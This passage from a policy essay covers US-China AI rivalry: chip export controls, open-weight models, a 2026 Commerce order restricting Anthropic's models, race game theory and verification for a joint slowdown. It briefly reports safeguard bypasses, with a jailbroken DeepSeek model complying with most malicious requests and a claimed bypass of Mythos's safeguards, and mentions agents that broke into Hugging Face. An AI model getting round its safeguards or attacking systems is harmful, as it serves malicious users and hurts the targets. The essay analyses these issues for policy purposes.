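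The revenue has been modest too. The $2.4 billion is less than 5 percent of the $54 billion Nvidia expected to earn from all its customers in the same quarter a year earlier. Sales could be far larger if Beijing allowed them, since China provided 26 percent of Nvidia's revenue before the controls. But larger sales would also shrink the American lead.

On December 2, 2025, days before the H200 decision, Chhabra made the case to senators against selling chips to China. He called access to chips and chipmaking tools "the single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. He said the best American chips were about four times as capable as China's and that American companies probably made about a hundred times as many. He urged the government to refuse sales of the H200 as well as newer chips, and compared relaxing the controls to admitting China to the World Trade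 Organization.

He was speaking for a company that competes with Chinese developers and needs a lot of chips itself, so the controls help its business. But the policy has also lost Anthropic some business, because in September 2025 it stopped serving companies that are majority-owned by Chinese ones, wherever they operate.

The weakest part of the case for selling is the argument that American chips would only replace Chinese ones. A sale replaces a Huawei chip only if Huawei could have made one, and Khan and colleagues expected China's chip output in 2026 to be 1 to 2 percent of America's. They also found that Chinese developers could use H200s to match an American training cluster at about 50 percent higher cost, which the Chinese government might help to cover.

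A more cautious option is to sell China chips only after newer ones have replaced them. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent suggested in 2025 that Nvidia might sell China its Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B300, once they were no longer its best. The Washington Examiner's *China hawks urge caution as Bessent floats sales of top Nvidia chips* reports that he thought this could take 12 to 24 months. But developers buy chips in bulk and connect them, so enough old chips can do the work of new ones. A limit on the total compute sold would protect the American lead better than a limit on each chip's age.

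### Can someone oppose safety rules and favor chip sales?

In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander noted that some people who oppose safety rules because of China also want to sell it chips. He named David Sacks, who had questioned the Washington consensus that selling AI chips abroad would hurt the United States. Alexander thought that cutting the American compute advantage over China from 30 times to 1.7 times was orders of magnitude worse than any safety law. He concluded that these people were attached to a story about regulation and hadn't soberly analyzed the race.

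He also applied the chip sellers' arguments to safety rules. Some sellers say that a shortage of chips makes Chinese developers more efficient. By that reasoning, he argued, much stricter rules would make American developers more efficient too. Others say that a large American lead would frighten China into working harder, but then they can't consistently oppose a safety law on the grounds that it might shrink the lead.

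Whether the two positions conflict depends on what winning means. Someone who, like Sacks, wants the world to run on American technology can favor selling chips and oppose rules that delay American products or make them harder to sell. A later Brookings commentary draws a similar distinction, using an article by Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, and Tal Feldman. They thought tight controls made sense if AI was heading for superintelligence, and the commentary argued that looser controls might be right if it wasn't.

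A person who holds either view can't also argue that a brief delay would let China get the most powerful AI first and use it to dominate the world. That argument depends on model capability being decisive, and if it is, unrestricted chip sales are much more dangerous than a transparency law. The administration's AI Action Plan called denying adversaries advanced compute "a matter of both geostrategic competition and national security". Yet The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported that the head of BIS had pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster.

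Whether the two positions conflict also depends on the size of each policy. Someone who favors selling a limited number of H200s and opposes a licensing system with long queues could be consistent, because the queues might reduce America's lead more than the sales would. The charge of inconsistency is strongest against anyone who wants unlimited sales and also fears SB 53. It doesn't apply to the many China hawks who want less regulation at home and tighter limits on chip exports. The Republican-controlled House passed a bill to extend export controls to rented compute.

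The same arithmetic could support the AGI-governance camp's case for a slowdown. If ending smuggling adds 5 to 11 months to the lead, the country could take one or two of Amodei's waits and still be further ahead than before. Better enforcement would also be cheap. Alexander put the bureau's budget for policing chips at about $50 million a year. But the waits would start at once, while an advantage in new chips takes time to affect models, and enforcement might fail, so supporters of a slowdown would have to get the controls working first.

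### The dispute over open-weight models

Chip controls can't stop Chinese companies from learning from American models or from giving their own away. In the summer of 2026, the models they gave away did so well that some people in Washington talked about banning open-weight models. Zhipu AI's GLM-5.2 was briefly the best open-weight model on one independent index, and its low price won business customers. Kimi K3 followed in July and was the largest open-weight model in the world.

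Executives at Anthropic and OpenAI privately warned officials that Chinese developers were catching up by distilling American models, according to the Internet Governance Project. Anthropic had made the complaint publicly in May, saying that Chinese developers opened thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect American models' answers. Both companies have a commercial interest in the complaint because they lose sales to cheap imitations, but some of the evidence comes from China. Anthropic cited an article in a Chinese state-owned outlet that called distillation a "back door" on which the country's developers depend. None of this evidence shows how much of any Chinese model's ability came from distillation.

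On July 24 Huang published an open letter, "Open Weights and American AI Leadership", urging Washington not to restrict open-weight models. More than 100 companies signed it, but Anthropic did not. Nvidia stood to gain from open-weight models, since everyone who runs one needs chips, but the letter's claim that an open ecosystem helps American leadership still deserves an answer.

If the government stopped American companies from publishing their models, Chinese developers could no longer download and study them. That could protect the American lead in capability, but only if the American models were better than the open-weight models China already had. Companies abroad that want a model they can run and modify themselves would turn to Chinese ones, so American models would be less widely adopted.

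A ban on using Chinese models in the United States would deny their developers some customers, but it wouldn't slow work in Beijing and could make American startups pay more for AI. Neither ban would stop distillation, because Chinese developers can copy the answers of closed models. To prevent that, companies need to detect fake accounts and share what they learn, which Anthropic wants Congress to make easier.

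Safety is a separate reason to limit open models, since users can remove a model's safeguards and nobody can recall it after its release. Anthropic cited a federal test in which DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to bypass its safeguards, compared with 8 percent for American models. This is a good reason to test dangerous models before their developers publish them, but an American law can't make Chinese developers run those tests. Anthropic also thinks Chinese companies are starting to keep their best models closed, which would make the dispute less important.

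### The June 2026 order on Anthropic's models

On June 12, 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, that the company needed an export license to give any foreign person access to Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5. Under export law, sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export, so the order covered Anthropic's foreign employees. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called it the first known use of export controls of this kind.

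An administration official explained the decision in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), saying that another company had said it could get past Mythos's safeguards and that the administration had unsuccessfully asked Anthropic to pause the release. The official wanted the model locked down until the government had strengthened its own defenses, perhaps within weeks. RANE (2026), a risk intelligence firm, said that the warning reportedly came from Amazon and that the White House was worried about China's access.

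Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) disputed the danger. The company said the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. As Anthropic understood it, the method was to ask the model to read some code and fix its flaws, which other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also do. The company wrote that recalling a model for this reason would stop nearly all new releases if the same standard applied to everyone.

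The order didn't require Anthropic to cut off Americans, but the company did so because it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time", as its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explained. Two weeks later the government let a small group of American cyber defenders and infrastructure companies use Mythos again. A Commerce Department spokesman told Fortune (2026) that officials had worked to keep America "the global leader in AI while safeguarding our security".

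On June 30 Lutnick withdrew the controls, citing the bureau's evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Anthropic had added filters that blocked more cybersecurity requests and some routine coding, and had promised the government early access to future models. The company restored service on July 1.

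The government had a serious worry that Chinese hackers could get past the safeguards and use one of America's best hacking tools, which the chip controls in force would not have prevented. But its order, which came ten days after Trump signed an executive order disclaiming any mandatory license for new models, kept a leading American product off the market for almost three weeks. No transparency law has caused such a delay. Anyone who opposes safety rules because they slow American companies should count this delay against the order too, even though its purpose was to keep technology from foreigners.

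The order was also much broader than a concern about China required. Anthropic already refused customers in China and companies with Chinese majority owners, and Chhabra had asked the government to make other developers do the same. An order limited to those customers might have left Americans and allies with access, though the fraudulent accounts suggest that some Chinese users would still have got through, since an online user's nationality is harder to check than a chip's shipping address.

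Anthropic said in its statement that government officials should be able to block unsafe releases through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

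## Whether the United States and China could slow down together

The argument that regulation helps China is much weaker if China slows down too. If developers in both countries wait three months before using a new model in research, neither country gains on the other. Many people in the AGI-governance camp therefore want an agreement with Beijing. Lifland thinks a long slowdown would probably require one, and the employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* asked for an international effort. In September Amodei wanted democracies to try to coordinate with authoritarian governments "to the extent this is possible", and warned that checking compliance would be hard.

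### The choice as a game

Suppose the United States and China must each choose whether to restrain their developers or let them race, without knowing what the other will choose. Leading alone is worth 100 to a country, sharing the lead is worth 70, and falling behind is worth 20. A catastrophe leaves both with nothing, so the expected value of each outcome is its value multiplied by the chance of avoiding a catastrophe.

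The table gives the American payoffs under two views of the danger. China's are the same with the countries swapped. All the numbers are invented.

| What happens | Catastrophe risk, low-risk view | US payoff | Catastrophe risk, high-risk view | US payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 0% | 70 | 0% | 70 |
| Only the US races | 5% | 95 | 40% | 60 |
| Only China races | 5% | 19 | 40% | 12 |
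| Both race | 10% | 63 | 50% | 35 |

On the low-risk view, the United States does better by racing whether or not China does. It gets 95 instead of 70 if China restrains itself, and 63 instead of 19 if China races. China reasons the same way, so both race and get 63, although both would have preferred the 70 from mutual restraint. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Each country has little reason to trust the other's promise to slow down, because the other would gain by breaking it.

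On the high-risk view, racing alone brings only 60, so each country prefers restraint if it expects the other to hold back. But if its rival races, a country gets 12 by holding back and 35 by racing too. This is a stag hunt, named after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if none of them leaves to chase a hare. With these numbers, a country should restrain its developers only if it thinks the other is at least 70 percent likely to do the same.

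The prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt once the risk from a single racing country passes 30 percent. That threshold would fall to 7 percent if being alone in front were worth 75 instead of 100. Someone who doubts that coming first brings lasting power, as Scott Alexander does, can therefore favor mutual restraint without expecting a disaster.

The two governments may also disagree about the risk. If China thought it was low and the United States thought it was high, China would race whatever the United States did, and the best American response would be to race too. An agreement would therefore fail if either government thought the risk was low.

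### What scholars say about the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, presents the best-known mathematical model of an AI race. In the model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 to 1, and a higher *s* slows the team down. The team with the highest skill minus *s* finishes first, and the probability that the world then avoids disaster equals that team's *s*.

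How much care the teams take depends on their enmity, *e*. At 0, a team is just as happy for a rival to succeed safely as to succeed itself. At 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. In the simplest version, no team knows how skilled anyone is, including itself, and every team chooses:

*s* = μ / (*n* × *e*), up to a maximum of 1

Here *n* is the number of teams and μ measures how widely their skill varies. If μ is 1, two teams that are bitter enemies each choose a safety level of 0.5, which leaves a 50 percent chance of disaster. Halving their enmity removes the danger. If three more bitter enemies join instead, the chance of disaster rises to 80 percent.

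In the model, teams that know more about their own and their rivals' abilities also tend to take more risks, because a team that finds itself slightly behind can overtake by dropping precautions. Published comparisons of American and Chinese AI models could have this effect. But the teams in the model can't make enforceable agreements, and countries that could make one would need information to enforce it. The model's main assumption is that the first team to finish takes everything. If a country could still do well by coming second, it would have less reason to drop precautions.

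Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, doubts that there is a race of this kind. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2026), as quoted by Rendall and colleagues, he concluded that the story of China racing for superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". If he is right, Americans could provoke the race they fear by preparing for it. His argument assumes that China's public behavior is a good guide to its intentions. The AI Plus plan supports his view, but a government that had decided to race might not announce it.

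In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, published in October 2026, Rendall and colleagues accept much of this and describe three dangers of racing. The United States might lose, the race might start a war, or people might lose control of AI. They think war could come from miscalculation, because nobody can count AI systems the way they count missiles, so each side might overestimate its own strength. A country might also attack to stop its rival from gaining a decisive advantage, though they give reasons to doubt that it would. Both countries have nuclear weapons, and their leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. They think an attack would be more likely if one side's AI were visibly improving itself very quickly.

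The third danger depends on the assumption that safe AGI takes longer to build than unsafe AGI, so a country in a hurry will neglect safety. This is plausible, but least certain for precautions that also make a product more reliable. The paper also assumes that China can still be kept out of a race. It cites the decision to sell China H200 chips as evidence that even Washington isn't consistently racing, but that evidence weakened a month later, when the Commerce Department restricted China's access to rented compute.

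### What inspectors would have to check

Arms control agreements can fail without inspections. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which provided for no inspections, and then ran a huge secret biological weapons program. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles let the United States and the Soviet Union inspect each other's bases, and the two countries destroyed almost 2,700 missiles.

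Inspections can make restraint worthwhile even in a prisoner's dilemma. On the low-risk view, a country that cheats gets 95 if nobody notices, but only 63 if its rival notices in time to start racing again. Cheating becomes worse than restraint once the chance of detection passes 78 percent.

Inspectors would first need to know where the advanced chips are. A few companies make nearly all of them, so inspectors could start counting at the factory. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* describes a bill, the Chip Security Act, that would require exported American chips to have security features, which might include regularly contacting a server to confirm their location. Exporters would have to report evidence that chips had been diverted. The bill would not cover chips that Huawei makes and sells in China, so Beijing would have to declare those.

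Large data centers are easier to find because they need so much electricity and cooling. But a satellite image can't show whether the chips inside are training a new model or answering customers' questions. To find out, inspectors would need meters on the site or access to the computers' records.

Yonadav Shavit suggested a way to check training runs in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Chips would occasionally save a digital fingerprint of the model they were training, and the developer would keep a record of the training data and methods. An inspector could then repeat small parts of the training and see whether the fingerprints matched, without the developer having to publish the model.

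A limit on automated research would be harder to check than a limit on training, because a company could break it with models and chips it already had. This is why Amodei calls giving evaluators employee-like access the key step in verifying a promise to slow down. Neither government is likely to welcome foreigners with that kind of access, which would also be very useful for spying.

| Task | What exists in late 2026 | What is missing |
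|---|---|---|
| Count chips | American export licenses; a proposed law on chip security | A shared register that includes Chinese chips |
| Monitor data centers | Satellite images; American rules on identifying some foreign users | Meters or inspectors in each other's data centers |
| Inspect training runs | Technical proposals; voluntary testing by the US government | A right to inspect the other country's runs |
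| Check automated research | Outside evaluators in some American companies | Comparable access in China, and a way to share findings |

Even a complete system for counting chips might not work indefinitely. Rendall and colleagues expect better algorithms to eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware, which inspectors couldn't track. Counting chips is therefore a more promising basis for a slowdown of a few years than for a permanent ban.

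### The talks of 2026

Official talks on AI began under President Biden. According to Fudan University, he and Xi Jinping met in San Francisco in November 2023 and agreed to hold a dialogue, and their officials met in Geneva the following May. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls the Geneva meeting a mismatch. Washington sent technical experts led by Tarun Chhabra, who later joined Anthropic, while Beijing sent political and foreign policy officials. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* says China saw the talks as a way to steady the whole relationship, and the Americans as a matter of national security and technology.

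The two governments then held no official talks on AI for more than two years, as Xiao (2026) noted in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*. Trump and Xi agreed to resume talks during Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The first session took place during trade talks in September, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), which cited China's commerce ministry.

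After Xi's state visit to Washington from September 23 to 25, both governments published short statements on AI, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes. The American statement, from the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with another exchange by November, and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". China's State Council described the same dialogue and channel but wrote "AI" instead of "SI". Trump prefers "SI" as a name for AI in general, so the difference in wording doesn't mean that Washington had agreed to discuss only superhuman systems.

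Naharnet's *China, US to open AI 'communication channel' after summit* (2026) reported that the US-China summit produced few breakthroughs. It contrasted Trump, who has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI threatens humanity, with Xi, who said that people must keep AI under control. According to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. Neither cited passage mentions slowing down.

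Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on November 10 that he expected the two sides to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and to use the channel to alert each other to serious incidents. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

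The channel could still be useful. If agents like the ones that broke into Hugging Face attacked a Chinese company, Beijing might take it for an attack by the American government, and a quick call could correct the mistake. Neither country would have to trust the other much, because both lose if an accident turns into a conflict.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He referred first to "any military decisions" and then to "major military actions", which left the scope unclear. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) called the outcome "minimum guardrails", but keeping a person involved in military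 decisions does not limit how fast companies improve their models. The two leaders are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

### Would China cheat, and does it care?

China has reasons to cheat on an agreement to slow down, but Chinese companies have far fewer advanced chips than American ones, so a secret project large enough to reach the frontier would take a big share of the country's supply. Chips rented abroad would make it harder to count how many China is using. An inspection system would also have to reassure Beijing, which has its own reasons for suspicion because American companies often keep their best models private for months.

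Whether China shares the concern is harder to judge. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects statements by Chinese officials and scholars, including a call by Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University for the two countries to build trust and "address the existential risks of AI". MIRI, Eliezer Yudkowsky's institute, wants a worldwide halt, so it has a reason to look for such signals. But China's own cybersecurity standards committee has also warned about losing control of AI. The foreign ministry, however, dismissed American calls for a slowdown.

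AI Safety in China reports that one Tsinghua University scholar who favors cooperation considered a "sweeping cooperation framework" unrealistic. She preferred narrow projects, such as exchanges on safety testing, joint exercises and ways to communicate about incidents.

The United States may be less likely than China to join a slowdown. Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" in September, and *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue includes no commitment to slow development. Washington seems to hold the game's low-risk view at least as firmly as Beijing.

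Two countries can share safety research even if they don't trust each other. Rendall and colleagues recall that the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, which hinder the unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. Neither superpower wanted the other to lose control of a bomb. An American company could likewise make Chinese models safer without a treaty by publishing a method for keeping AI agents under control. It would have to leave out methods that also made models more capable.

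### Would a slowdown let China catch up?

How a joint slowdown would affect the American lead depends on what the two countries agree to limit. If both wait three months after each big advance, the lead stays about the same. If they cap capability for a year, Chinese developers who are seven to nine months behind could reach the cap before the year ends. They would then be level with American companies when the cap lifted, although the American companies would still have more chips.

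This creates a problem for negotiators, because equal waits protect the American lead and would keep China in second place for as long as the agreement lasts. Beijing would prefer a shared ceiling, which lets China catch up. China might still accept equal waits if it feared a catastrophe or expected to fall further behind in an open race. Washington might accept a ceiling if it feared a catastrophe more than a tie.

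The length of the slowdown matters too. Bessent thought China's chip industry was "probably many years behind". A slowdown of a year or two, as Amodei hopes for, would leave most of that gap in place. A slowdown of many years, as Lifland wants, could give China time to make its own advanced chips, and the United States would then lose its main advantage.

### Chip controls during negotiations

Amodei said in November that he wants to coordinate with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". He rejects a pause partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". For the same reason, Anthropic wants the controls to protect democracies' lead in compute. A larger lead would also let American companies slow down with less fear of being overtaken.

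Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a similar case in 2024, arguing that the United States could "cash in" part of a healthy lead to work on safety, and could negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. The game partly supports this. Suppose chip controls were so strict that China would fall behind even if it raced. On the high-risk view, racing against the United States would then be worth 10 to China (20 × 0.5), less than the 12 it would get by holding back.

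That reasoning works only if the United States would slow down once China had. Rendall and colleagues object that Aschenbrenner took this for granted, although the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would follow human intentions. They also doubt that Washington could build such a lead without provoking an attack, or force Beijing to accept its terms without intolerable losses. And they warn that an American monopoly on superintelligence could help a dictator at home.

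Chip controls may also destroy the trust that a stag hunt requires. If Beijing sees them as a bid for dominance, it may put the chance of US restraint at only 50 percent. Racing would then be worth 47.5 to China and restraint 41, so China would race even if it took the high-risk view. The technology analyst Paul Triolo had criticized the assumptions behind the controls before Amodei wrote his essays. In *A Costly Illusion of Control*, published in The Cairo Review, he traced them partly to the belief that whoever reaches something like AGI first wins, which makes the competition look zero-sum.

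Chip controls and talks can coexist. The Commerce Department tightened its chip rules on November 16, 2026, and Trump and Xi still reached their understanding on military AI three days later. But neither side had to give up much for that understanding. An agreement to slow down would require China to give up progress and let inspectors in, and Beijing could reasonably ask for something in return.

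Chips are an obvious thing for Washington to offer Beijing. It could, for example, keep its present export controls until inspections began, then allow limited sales for as long as China complied. Older chips might not be enough, since Beijing has already restricted imports of the H200s that Washington agreed to sell. Brookings lists the controls among the issues that the dialogue has to address, but Amodei's promise to maintain them would rule out negotiating over them.
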